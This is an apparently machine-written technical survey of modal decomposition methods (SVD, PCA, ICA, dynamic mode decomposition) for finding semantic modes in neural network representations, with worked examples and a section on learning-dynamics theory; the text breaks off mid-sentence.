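# Modal analysis of neural representations: dominant semantic modes and their stability under perturbation

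## Modes, singular vectors and neural representations

Modal analysis describes a complicated system by a small number of independent patterns, called modes, ranked by strength. Engineers apply it to beams and aircraft, and fluid dynamicists apply it to turbulent wakes. In a neural network, the modes come from factorising a table of numbers, which contains either the vectors that encode words or the weights that turn one vector into another. Researchers can then ask whether the strongest modes of a trained network correspond to distinctions of meaning, such as animal versus plant, and whether the same modes reappear when someone changes the training data, random seed, weights or input.

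Much of the evidence comes from transformer language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream vector into a score (logit) for every token that could come next.

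Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input. A representation is any vector by which the network encodes a word, a token or an input at a given layer. The source of a mode limits what we can learn from it. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) point out in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* that a relation in the embedding matrix does not depend on any particular text and affects everything the model computes. A mode of activations, however, describes only the inputs that researchers chose to run.

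### Modes of motion and modes of data

The vocabulary of modes comes from mechanics. When a beam is struck and left to vibrate, its motion is a sum of normal modes, patterns in which every part moves at the same frequency and in a fixed phase relation to the others. Exciting one normal mode never excites another. Widnall (2009) explains in *Vibration, Normal Modes, Natural Frequencies, Instability* that once the external force ends, the motion depends only on the system's inherent properties. A beam's modes therefore depend on its mass and stiffness.

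An engineer can also fix sensors to the beam, record its movements and factorise the recordings. In fluid dynamics this is called proper orthogonal decomposition, and Taira, Brunton and colleagues (2017) note in *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* that it is the same procedure as principal component analysis. Its modes are statistical patterns in the measurements. In *Physical interpretation of the proper orthogonal modes using the singular value decomposition*, Kerschen and Golinval (2002) treat the physical meaning of these modes as something that needs its own argument.

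According to *A Nonsymmetric State-Variable Decomposition for Modal Analysis* (Feeny and Farooq, 2008), the two kinds of mode coincide when mass is evenly distributed, damping is light, and the excitation is an impulse or random. They differ in one of the paper's test systems, a chain of three masses with the first twice as heavy as the others. Its two slowest normal modes have the shapes (0.36, 0.59, 0.72) and (−0.71, 0, 0.71), which lie about 75 degrees apart. A plain factorisation of the recordings always returns directions at right angles, so it cannot return both modes, however long the recording. Weighting the data by the known masses corrects this.

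A mode of a neural network's embedding table is a pattern of covariation among the items in it, and a different choice of items or scaling can give a different pattern. Unlike the modes of a vibrating structure, these modes involve no motion and no masses to weight by. The analogy is mostly in the method of splitting the data into modes, and in the hope that a few modes will be enough to describe them. In fluids, a few modes are enough for some flows but not others. Taira and colleagues show a smooth flow past a flat wing that two modes and the average flow reproduce very well. In a turbulent flow past another wing, the first four modes account for only about 19% of the fluctuations.

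### The factorisation

Put n items in the rows of a matrix X, with d coordinates each. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes X as a sum of simple terms:

X = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

The vectors uⱼ are orthonormal, as are the vectors vⱼ. Each term is a mode. The vector vⱼ is a direction in representation space, and uⱼ gives the position of every item along that direction, up to scale, because Xvⱼ = σⱼuⱼ. The singular value σⱼ is the mode's strength. Flipping the signs of uⱼ and vⱼ together leaves the term unchanged, so it is arbitrary whether animals come out positive and plants negative or the reverse.

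Singular values are square roots of eigenvalues:

XXᵀuⱼ = σⱼ²uⱼ and XᵀXvⱼ = σⱼ²vⱼ

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of item vectors, which is a measure of the items' similarity. These similarities are therefore enough to compute the item patterns and strengths of all the modes, without the vectors themselves.

Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the average row from every row of X, giving a centred matrix X꜀. The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C = X꜀ᵀX꜀/(n − 1). The eigenvalue λⱼ = σⱼ²/(n − 1), where σⱼ is now a singular value of X꜀, is the variance of the items along component j. Its share of the total variance is σⱼ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The first component, PC1, has the most variance.

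Keeping only the r strongest terms gives the r-mode approximation of the matrix with the least squared error. This guarantee applies only to reconstruction. Taira and colleagues note, among other weaknesses, that the method ranks modes by energy rather than by importance to the dynamics and ignores correlations beyond second order. A dominant mode is a mode with one of the largest singular values, regardless of its meaning or its effect on the network's output. A semantic mode is one along which items line up or split by a distinction of meaning, whatever its rank.

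### From word ratings to language models

Psychologists were factorising tables of word ratings long before anyone trained an embedding. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957) treated meaning as a variable that could be studied scientifically, much like emotion or intelligence. In this tradition, people rate words on scales such as warm–cold, soft–hard and ugly–beautiful, and factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, reduces the many scales to a few dimensions. Three dimensions recurred: Evaluation (good or bad), Potency (strong or weak) and Activity (active or passive). Researchers found them in some 30 language communities, and Kozlowski and colleagues have since looked for them in the embeddings of language models. Although the three dimensions were robust, the weight of a given scale on a given factor shifted in attitude research with the class of concepts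 that people rated.

Latent semantic analysis used text instead of raters. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) used the SVD to reduce a large table of terms by documents to about 100 orthogonal factors. They represented each document as a list of about 100 weights, and each search query in the same way, as a pseudo-document. They aimed to improve retrieval by matching queries to documents through word co-occurrence as well as shared words.

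Word2vec, a shallow network from 2013, learns word vectors by predicting words from their neighbours. It doesn't run an SVD, but Levy and Goldberg showed that one of its training methods implicitly factorises a table of word associations, whose entries measure how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) places this result in the same line of work. The result makes it reasonable to look for semantic modes in larger networks, but it doesn't settle what those networks contain, since a transformer does much more than factorise one table.

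### Four words

A small example can show how a semantic mode arises. Its items come from *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), which factorises a table linking a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose to their properties. The two animals can move, and each item has a property of its own: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals.

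Similarities alone are enough, and round numbers keep the arithmetic short. Let every word have similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its sibling (canary with salmon, oak with rose) and 0.2 with the other two words. The matrix XXᵀ is then:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Salmon | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Oak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rose | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

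Its eigenvectors are easy to check by hand. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9 in every row. Multiplying it by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1 in the animal rows and −1.1 in the plant rows. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the canary row and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 in the plant rows.

| Mode | Pattern (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | Eigenvalue σ² | Singular value σ | Share of variance once the mean is gone |
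|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | +, +, +, + | 1.9 | 1.38 | none |
| Animal against plant | +, +, −, − | 1.1 | 1.05 | 52% |
| Canary against salmon | +, −, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Oak against rose | 0, 0, +, − | 0.5 | 0.71 | 24% |

The strongest mode reflects only that all four words are somewhat similar, so it does not distinguish between them. Subtracting the mean removes this mode and leaves the other three unchanged, because each of their patterns sums to zero. The mode that separates animals from plants then becomes PC1. Whether the first mode is semantic therefore depends on whether the mean is subtracted during preprocessing.

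The calculation did not use the label "animal". If siblings have similarity a and other pairs b, the eigenvalues are 1 + a + 2b, 1 + a − 2b (the broad split) and, twice, 1 − a (the fine splits). The broad split therefore has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones exactly when a is larger than b. Saxe and colleagues interpret their own decomposition similarly, saying that the animal–plant dimension has a large singular value because it explains more of the training set than the bird–fish and flower–tree dimensions do.

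The two fine splits are degenerate, meaning that they have the same eigenvalue, so the plane they span is well defined but the choice of axes within it is arbitrary. For example, the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which sets canary and oak against salmon and rose, is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5, although it corresponds to no obvious distinction of meaning. Software may still return this pattern, because the axes it returns depend on the details of the computation.

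Equal pairs are fairly common outside toy examples. Taira and colleagues explain that a travelling wave needs two real-valued modes, because sin(ξ − ct) = cos(ct) sin(ξ) − sin(ct) cos(ξ) combines two fixed shapes a quarter of a wavelength apart. The two modes together describe one wave, so interpreting each separately would be a mistake.

### Strength, meaning and stability

A mode can be strong without being meaningful, as the uniform mode is. The mode that separates canary from salmon is meaningful but weak, with less than half the eigenvalue of the mode that separates animals from plants. A mode is stable if it keeps its direction, or its pattern over the items, under a perturbation, meaning any deliberate or accidental change to the data, seed, sample, weights or input. A large singular value does not ensure stability, which also depends on the spectral gap, the distance to the neighbouring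 singular values. Perturbation theory addresses how far the four similarities can move before the animal–plant mode starts to mix with the others.

A mode's strength, meaning and stability each need separate evidence. The singular values measure its strength. Showing that it has meaning requires comparing it with something outside the factorisation, such as category labels or human ratings. The comparison should preferably be chosen in advance, because it is easy to interpret almost any sorted list of words after seeing it. Testing stability requires comparing at least two decompositions.

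Taira and colleagues summarise experiments on air flowing over an open cavity, in which the strongest mode held 15 to 20% of the energy and the first seven held half. Those figures don't show whether the modes stay the same under other conditions. The experimenters also compared the modes across four flow speeds by checking how nearly orthogonal they were, and found them alike although the average flow differed. This similarity supports the inference that the turbulence had the same structure at all four speeds.

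### More features than dimensions

A deeper reason why modes may fail to match single concepts is that a network may represent more features than it has dimensions. Suppose that it encodes each feature of its input, such as "is written in French", as a direction, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent the extra features, and called this superposition. It causes interference, meaning that reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

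"Toy Models of Superposition" describes small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

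An SVD cannot recover the pentagon's five features, because a matrix with two columns has at most two modes. If the features vary independently and equally, the activations have the same variance in every direction of the plane, so the two modes have equal strength and their orientation in the plane is arbitrary.

A neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition, because orthogonal feature directions need not line up with the neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the feature directions, which must overlap while still allowing a single decoder of a given class to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. PCA can find orthogonal features that are rotated relative to the neurons, provided that they are uncorrelated and differ in variance, but overlap is an obstacle. Recovery also depends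 heavily on the type of decoder. For two features stored in one dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rare, while any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

Real features are correlated, however, which partly restores the role of the dominant modes. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features a and b tend to occur together and there is room for only one, their toy network stores the principal component (a + b)/√2 and discards the difference. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, on records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Interference can help in this setting. For example, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas" because the two words often share a passage. They count PCA itself as a form of superposition, in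 which correlated features overlap so that each helps reconstruct the others.

In one of these autoencoders, the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in the plane of their two strongest principal components, the same circle that PCA finds in the raw word counts. A linear decoder recovers the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), although no two months are orthogonal. Both components are strong and the plane is clearly semantic, but neither axis corresponds to a single month. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) likewise notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

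The one available count of how much of a vocabulary behaves like the months is not encouraging for linear methods. In an 800-dimensional autoencoder, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, at a lenient threshold, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one.

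## How to set up a modal decomposition of a model

In the example of the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the similarities were already worked out. With a trained model, the analyst has to decide which vectors to collect, how to rescale them, how many modes to keep and what to call them. The factorisation itself takes one line of code, but these decisions can change which mode comes out first and whether it means anything.

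### Choosing the matrix

A mode means something different in each of the matrices that a network offers.

| Matrix | What one mode is |
|---|---|
| Embedding or unembedding | A pattern over the vocabulary, with its direction in representation space |
| Activations over a corpus | A pattern of variation at one layer, in that corpus |
| Class or concept means | A contrast between classes |
| Differences between matched inputs | A movement that recurs when one property of the input changes |
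| Weight matrix | An input direction, the output direction it turns into, and the gain |
| Jacobian of a layer | The same, but only for small changes around one input |

The analysis that takes the least compute needs no input. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) factorised the unembedding matrices of three open models without running them. Each row of an unembedding matrix corresponds to one token, so a mode pairs a direction in the residual stream with a list of the tokens whose logits rise or fall along it. In most other weight matrices, neither the rows nor the columns correspond to tokens, so the modes are harder to name.

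The activations come from running the model on a corpus. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), M texts of L tokens give M × L rows of activations at each point in the residual stream. Language may be a strong mode if the corpus is half French and half English, but not if every text is in English.

An analyst interested in one distinction can construct the matrix to emphasise it. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran the same mathematics problems through four models in eleven languages. One method averages the activations for each language and factorises the eleven means, which yields at most ten contrasts. The other subtracts from each activation the average over all translations of the same problem, scales each remainder to length 1 and runs PCA on the results. The subtraction removes much of the problem's content but leaves whatever translation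 changes, which includes wording and tokenisation as well as language.

A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. Its leading mode is the small change to the input that the layer amplifies most. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, point out that the Jacobian changes from input to input, so a mode found for one sentence may not hold for another.

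### Centring and one outlier token

Subtracting the mean removed the uniform mode of the four words. In an unembedding matrix, it also removes the average row, which adds the same amount to every logit and so has no effect on the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them. Miyashita did not subtract the mean, and found a first singular value 5.9 times the second in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3.8 times in Gemma-2-2B and 1.9 times in GPT-OSS-120B. Some of that gap may come from a component that has no effect on the output.

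Besides the mean, it is worth subtracting the contribution of the prompt's instructions. To do this, *DMDIntel* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) runs the prompt template without the input sentence and subtracts the resulting vector from every token's activation.

Centring does not help against outliers. Transformers often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, typically the first. Suppose we add a fifth row to the earlier four words, which each have length 1, for a beginning-of-sequence token of length 20 at right angles to the others. After centring, the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1, −4), which contrasts the words with the outlier, has the eigenvalue (4 × 1.9 + 16 × 400)/20 = 320.4, while the eigenvalue of the animal–plant mode is still 1.1.

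| Preprocessing, with the mean subtracted each time | PC1 | Share of PC1 | Share of the animal–plant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five rows as they are | Words against outlier | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Every row first scaled to length 1 | Words against outlier | 36% | 34% |
| Outlier row dropped | Animal against plant | 52% | 52% |

The animal–plant direction is the same in all three cases, and only its rank and share change. Scaling the rows reduces the outlier's lead but does not remove it, because the outlier still points in a direction that the words do not.

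Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved the general result for an uncentred matrix:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

Here M is the squared length of the outlier, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the other rows, and α is the fraction of R that lies along the outlier's direction. σ₁² is at least M + αR because it is the largest sum of squared projections onto any one direction, and M + αR is that sum for the outlier's direction. In the example, M = 400, R = 4 and α = 0, so the first mode holds at least 400/404, or 99%, of the total squared length before centring.

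Dropping the first position is the usual remedy, but it doesn't always work. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that it cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It is also better to drop the row after running the model than to leave the token out of the input. Without a beginning-of-sequence token, Gemma-2-2B has no massive activations, but *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that its predictions also get worse, so the analyst would be studying the model in an unusual state.

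*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses a quick check for whether PC1 reflects vector length. It correlates PC1 with length, then repeats the PCA after scaling every vector to length 1. If PC1 disappears in the second run, it mostly reflected length.

### Whitening, pooling and weighting

Whitening rescales the space so that the data have equal variance in every direction. PCA on whitened data is therefore pointless, because all the eigenvalues are equal. Whitening is useful before a method that ranks directions by something other than variance, or when the covariance comes from a different corpus. In the second case, the strong modes are the directions in which the data vary more than that corpus does. Whitening can also change how sets of features rank against each other. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) measured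 how well several sets of features at one layer predict the same features at the next, and the ranking reversed when they skipped whitening.

Pooling replaces the vectors of a text's tokens with their average. Suppose a text's topic contributes variance 1 to each token's vector, and each token's identity contributes variance 10, independently from token to token. Before pooling, token identity is the strongest mode. Averaging over 100 tokens cuts its variance to 0.1 and leaves the topic's at 1, so topic becomes PC1. But a fixed outlier at the first position adds an amount proportional to 1/length to the average, so if the texts differ in length, PC1 may simply measure length.

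In an embedding matrix every token counts once, so a rare misspelling has as much weight as "the". Multiplying each row by the square root of its token's frequency makes the modes reflect how often tokens occur in text. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) applies this weighting to the training data, in a table of the probability that each continuation y follows each context x. If a context is always followed by the same continuation, and that continuation never follows anything else, the pair forms a mode of strength √q(x) in the weighted table, where q(x) is the context's frequency. The strength is 0.1 for a context that accounts for 1% of the text and 0.01 for one that accounts for 0.01%. Without the weighting, both would have strength 1.

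### How many modes to keep

The commonest rule is to keep enough modes to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%:

explained variance of r modes = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

The rule works when the network is simple. For small transformers trained on an artificial process, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that three components explain 89 to 99% of the variance just before the unembedding. In larger models, the rule can discard what the analyst is looking for. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned on two datasets in turn. A linear classifier could identify from the activations which dataset an item came from, but the two groups overlapped completely in the first two components, and the first ten together explained less than 30% of the variance.

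An outlier makes the share of variance explained almost meaningless. In the five-row example, one mode explains 99.3% of the variance but carries no information about the words. Delisle and Tan give a correction for methods that reproduce PC1 almost perfectly. If PC1 has share w₁ of the variance, multiplying the reported unexplained share by 1/(1 − w₁) gives the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1. They tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are dictionaries trained to rebuild each activation from a few of many learned directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

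Other measures summarise the whole spectrum in one number. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

The participation ratio equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. It is 2.6 for the four centred words, whose eigenvalues are 1.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and adding the outlier lowers it to 1.01. Dhor and Chen use a stricter effective rank, Σλⱼ/λ₁, which gives 1.9 for the same words. By this measure, the vectors that attention adds at one layer of Qwen3-8B-Base have an effective rank of 10.8 out of 4,096 dimensions. Both measures describe how concentrated the variance is, but they don't identify which modes are real.

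To decide which modes to keep, the analyst needs a comparison with noise. The analyst can shuffle the entries of each column of the matrix independently, which preserves each coordinate's variance but breaks the correlations between coordinates. After about a hundred shuffles, the analyst keeps the modes whose eigenvalues exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so shuffling single tokens sets the threshold too low, and it is safer to move whole documents as blocks.

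Random matrix theory gives a threshold without shuffling. If all n × d entries are independent noise with variance s², then for large n and d the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay below the Marchenko–Pastur edge:

λ₊ = s²(1 + √(d/n))²

With 10,000 activations in 1,000 dimensions, noise alone can produce an eigenvalue 1.7 times the average. With the means of 200 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, it can produce one about 30 times the average, so a few large eigenvalues from a small set of concepts are weak evidence of structure. Real activations are correlated and have outliers, and with a large corpus nearly any genuine correlation will exceed this noise limit. Exceeding it is a minimum requirement, and sampling noise can still make the estimated direction of a mode imprecise even when the mode meets it.

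### Naming the modes

Analysts usually name a mode by sorting the items along it and reading the items at both ends. Miyashita's code lists only the twenty tokens with the highest scores, so it shows only one end of each mode, and the mode's arbitrary sign determines which end.

To interpret a direction inside the network, the analyst can multiply it by the unembedding matrix and read off the tokens with the highest logits. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does this for ten components meant to control a model's tendency to agree with its user. One side decodes to words such as "reasoning", "formally" and "fact". The other decodes to a mix of agreement words, such as "indeed", and code fragments, such as "MockMvc". A label like "analysis against agreement" would sound convincing but leave out the code fragments.

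A numerical coherence score is a limited safeguard. Miyashita's score is the average cosine similarity among the unembedding vectors of a mode's top tokens. The highest-scoring modes in Qwen2.5-1.5B are full of Korean characters, and the highest-scoring mode in Gemma-2-2B is full of English words spelled with the old long s. Miyashita acknowledges that the score may reflect a shared script or function rather than shared meaning. The score is also partly circular, because tokens with large projections on the same direction tend to have similar vectors.

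Correlating the modes with human ratings or a taxonomy adds outside evidence, but testing many pairs makes chance correlations more likely. Twenty modes and ten rating scales give 200 correlations, and about ten would pass a 5% significance test even if none were real.

Two controls should therefore be standard. The first is to propose a name using half of the items and test it on the other half, ideally with a rater who has to predict the scores from the name alone. Punglia and colleagues do something similar for whole subspaces. They fit their language directions on one set of problems and then measure how much of a translation difference v from another set falls within them:

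ρ = ‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

The columns of U are the fitted directions. A random subspace of r directions in d dimensions captures r/d on average, which is easy to beat. In Qwen2.5-7B, on held-out problems from the original set, 100 fitted directions captured 74.0% at one layer, while 100 random ones captured 2.8%. Ordinary PCA, which uses no language labels, was a much harder baseline to beat. At the layers where capture was lowest on the second set, PCA captured more than the ten directions from the language means in two of the four models (26.5% against 24.0%, and 34.6% against 32.8%). Much of what looked specific to language was shared with high-variance directions in general.

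As a second control, the analyst randomly rotates the axes within the same subspace and has the same people name the rotated axes. Rotating the animal–plant direction halfway towards the canary–salmon direction, for example, gives scores of 0.72 for the canary, 0.02 for the salmon and −0.37 for each plant. People could easily name this axis "how birdlike". If the rotated axes receive names as good as those of the original modes, the subspace carries meaning, but the analyst has no reason to treat its individual axes as the model's own concepts.

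### What fixes the directions

Nothing about meaning demands the right angles and the ordering by variance that PCA imposes, and other factorisations settle the directions differently.

| Method | What fixes the directions | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SVD, PCA | Right angles and decreasing variance | Arbitrary among modes of equal strength |
| Independent component analysis | Scores far from a bell curve | No natural order of strength |
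| Non-negative factorisation | No negative numbers | Needs non-negative data |
| Tensor decomposition | The same pattern across a third index | Needs data with that third index |
| Sparse autoencoder | Few directions active at once | Depends on the training run |
| Dynamic mode decomposition | How each state leads to the next | Needs ordered data |

Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from whitened data. Every rotation of whitened data has the same covariance, so ICA instead picks the rotation whose scores look least Gaussian. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that this suits language because a useful feature stays near zero for most tokens and becomes large for a few. On a million activations from GPT-2 Small, their fit met the strict convergence test at eight of twelve layers when they first scaled each activation to length 1, and at two when they did not. The resulting components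 predicted concepts from a handful of coordinates better than PCA components did.

The number of components also affects the results of ICA. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied ICA to pairs of texts such as English sentences and their French translations. With 32 or 64 components, the difference between the two sides of a pair was often concentrated in a few components. With many more, the difference was no longer concentrated or the fit failed to converge.

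Non-negative factorisation approximates a matrix by a product of two matrices without negative entries, so patterns can only be added, not subtracted. It would describe the four words with an animal pattern and a plant pattern instead of a single contrast between animals and plants. These patterns are easy to interpret. The method works on word counts or neuron outputs after a ReLU, but it can't be applied directly to the residual stream because values there can be negative.

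A tensor decomposition applies to a table with three or more indices, such as items by coordinates by layers, and fits item patterns and directions that recur at every layer with different weights. Under fairly mild conditions, requiring the same patterns and directions at every layer makes the terms unique even if they aren't orthogonal. Chen and Murfet start with a tensor of sequence probabilities but flatten it into a matrix of contexts by continuations and use the SVD, which loses this advantage.

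SAEs can have more directions than the space has dimensions, so in principle they can recover the five features of the pentagon, which neither PCA nor ICA can do. But several solutions may fit equally well. Delisle and Tan show that when training limits only how many directions are active, a strong isolated direction can come from one feature or from several whose perpendicular components cancel, and different runs produce different sets of directions.

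### Dynamic mode decomposition

The method closest to engineering modal analysis uses the order of the data. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) puts successive states in the columns of X and the state that follows each one in the columns of Y, then finds the matrix A for which AX is closest to Y. With the r strongest modes of X = UΣVᵀ, the calculation reduces to a small matrix:

Ã = UᵣᵀYVᵣΣᵣ⁻¹

The eigenvectors of the reduced linear operator, mapped back to the full space, are the modes. In work on beams such as *Vision-Based Structural Damage Identification in Vibrating Beams via Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2026), the eigenvalues describe how each mode oscillates and how fast it grows or decays. In a transformer, layer depth can replace time. An eigenvalue of 1.1 then means a component grows by 10% per layer, and a complex pair means it rotates within a plane.

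The modes need not be at right angles. If A has rows (1.1, 0.5) and (0, 0.8), its modes point along (1, 0) and (5, −3), about 31 degrees apart. A plain factorisation lacked this freedom for the chain of three masses. The analogy is limited because a beam obeys the same law throughout, while each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a single A averages over different maps. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) instead fits one operator per layer, though it does so to predict unstable training rather than to find semantic modes.

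Few studies apply DMD to trained language models, and there is little evidence that its modes are semantic. Kayal and Dashti fitted one linear map A for each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in seven models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the map accounted for about 99% of the next state's squared length in the middle layers, but essentially none of it in the first step after the embedding. The 99% partly reflects the similarity between consecutive states. On five subjects, the average error was 19.0% for DMD and 24.5% for copying the previous state.

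They then compared subjects by the subspaces of their 50 strongest modes. A subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. With only the single strongest mode, this fell to 44%, and agreement with a separate measure of semantic similarity was near chance. Any meaning the modes carry is therefore spread over many of them. Kayal and Dashti did not test whether ordinary PCA of the same activations would do as well, and they did not intervene on the modes.

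Joshi and colleagues run DMD along the token sequence instead of through the layers, in models fine-tuned to classify text. They score each word by how far it moves the activation along five modes, and report that the top words match a reference list better than those from PCA. GPT-4.1 made the reference list by judging which words mattered for the label. The result therefore shows agreement with a plausible reading of the text, but the classifier may have relied on different words.

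Dhor and Chen compare DMD with PCA most directly. They treat the output of attention as an external force on each token's state, and test the modes in GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model must choose between two names. Removing eight DMD modes cut the model's preference for the correct name by 25%, while removing eight principal components cut it by 60%. Removing random directions never cut it by more than 7%. The eigenvalues converged as the sample grew, but the sixteen modes the authors would select as most relevant to the task did not. The median agreement between subspaces selected from independent samples was only 0.29.

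## Theory: how training data give rise to semantic modes

The four-word calculation showed why a broad distinction makes a stronger mode than a fine one, but the similarities between words were given. A network has to learn them from examples. For a few simple networks, theorists can calculate exactly how training turns the statistics of the data into the modes of the final representation.

### One mode at a time

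Saxe and colleagues study a linear network with one hidden layer. Its input x identifies an item, such as the canary, and its target y lists the item's properties. The network computes h = W₁x and then ŷ = W₂h, and gradient descent adjusts both weight matrices to reduce the squared error between ŷ and y. A single matrix could compute everything W₂W₁ can, but it would learn differently.

Learning depends on the input–output correlation matrix Σ, the average of yxᵀ over the training examples. In its SVD, each mode has a strength sⱼ, a vector vⱼ with the positions of the items along some distinction, and a vector uⱼ with the properties that go with it. In the animal–plant mode, v is positive for the canary and the salmon, and u is positive for "can move". Saxe and colleagues assume that the initial weights are small and random, that the learning rate is low and that the inputs are uncorrelated.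 The product W₂W₁ then keeps the patterns uⱼ and vⱼ throughout training. Only the strength a of each mode changes, independently of the other modes:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

a(t) = s exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the mode's initial strength, and τ is a time constant that gets longer as the learning rate gets lower. The curve is S-shaped. A weak mode grows slowly at first, because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other layer and both are close to zero. Growth then speeds up, and levels off as the mode approaches its final strength s. A mode that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of s after

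t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.01, learning a mode takes about 2.6τ for s = 2 and 4.6τ for s = 1. At time 2τ, the stronger mode has reached 94% of its final strength and the weaker one 36%. The singular values for the four words were 1.38, 1.05 and 0.71, which give learning times of 3.6τ, 4.4τ and 6.0τ. The network would first learn what all four words have in common, then how animals differ from plants, and then how canary differs from salmon and oak from rose.

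A network with a single weight matrix does not learn strong modes before weak ones. Each mode starts near zero and grows as s(1 − exp(−t/τ)), so at time τ every mode has reached 63% of its final strength, whether it is strong or weak. Learning modes in sequence therefore requires both unequal modes in the data and at least two layers of weights.

The network usually learns broad distinctions first because, as with the four words, they tend to have larger singular values. Saxe and colleagues generated larger datasets by passing properties down a branching tree, with a small chance of change on each branch. They derived the SVD analytically and found that the item patterns follow the branches, and that broader patterns have larger singular values. This order of learning resembles the one in earlier simulations of a nonlinear network, which first separated animals from plants, then birds from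 fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

The broadest split is not always the strongest. Consider a tree with three levels of branching and eight items, where siblings have similarity r₁, cousins r₂ and all other pairs r₃. The broadest split has eigenvalue 1 + r₁ + 2r₂ − 4r₃ and the middle splits have 1 + r₁ − 2r₂, so the broadest is stronger only if r₂ is larger than r₃. If birds resemble fish less than they resemble plants, the bird–fish split is stronger than the animal–plant split. Saxe and colleagues use a case of this kind to explain why people are quicker to name a "bird" than an "animal" or a "robin".

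Learning mode by mode can also make a network temporarily predict that an item has a property it never has in the training data. In their simulation, the predicted value of "can fly" for the salmon first rises, because the early modes represent the salmon as a typical animal and one of the two animals flies. The value falls again once the bird–fish mode has grown. A network with one weight matrix provably never shows this rise and fall.

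Noise sets a lower limit on which categories a network can pick up. Suppose a category has K₁ items and K₂ properties, and each of its items has each of its properties with probability p, against a background probability of q. In a table of N₁ items by N₂ properties, the network learns the category only if its coherence

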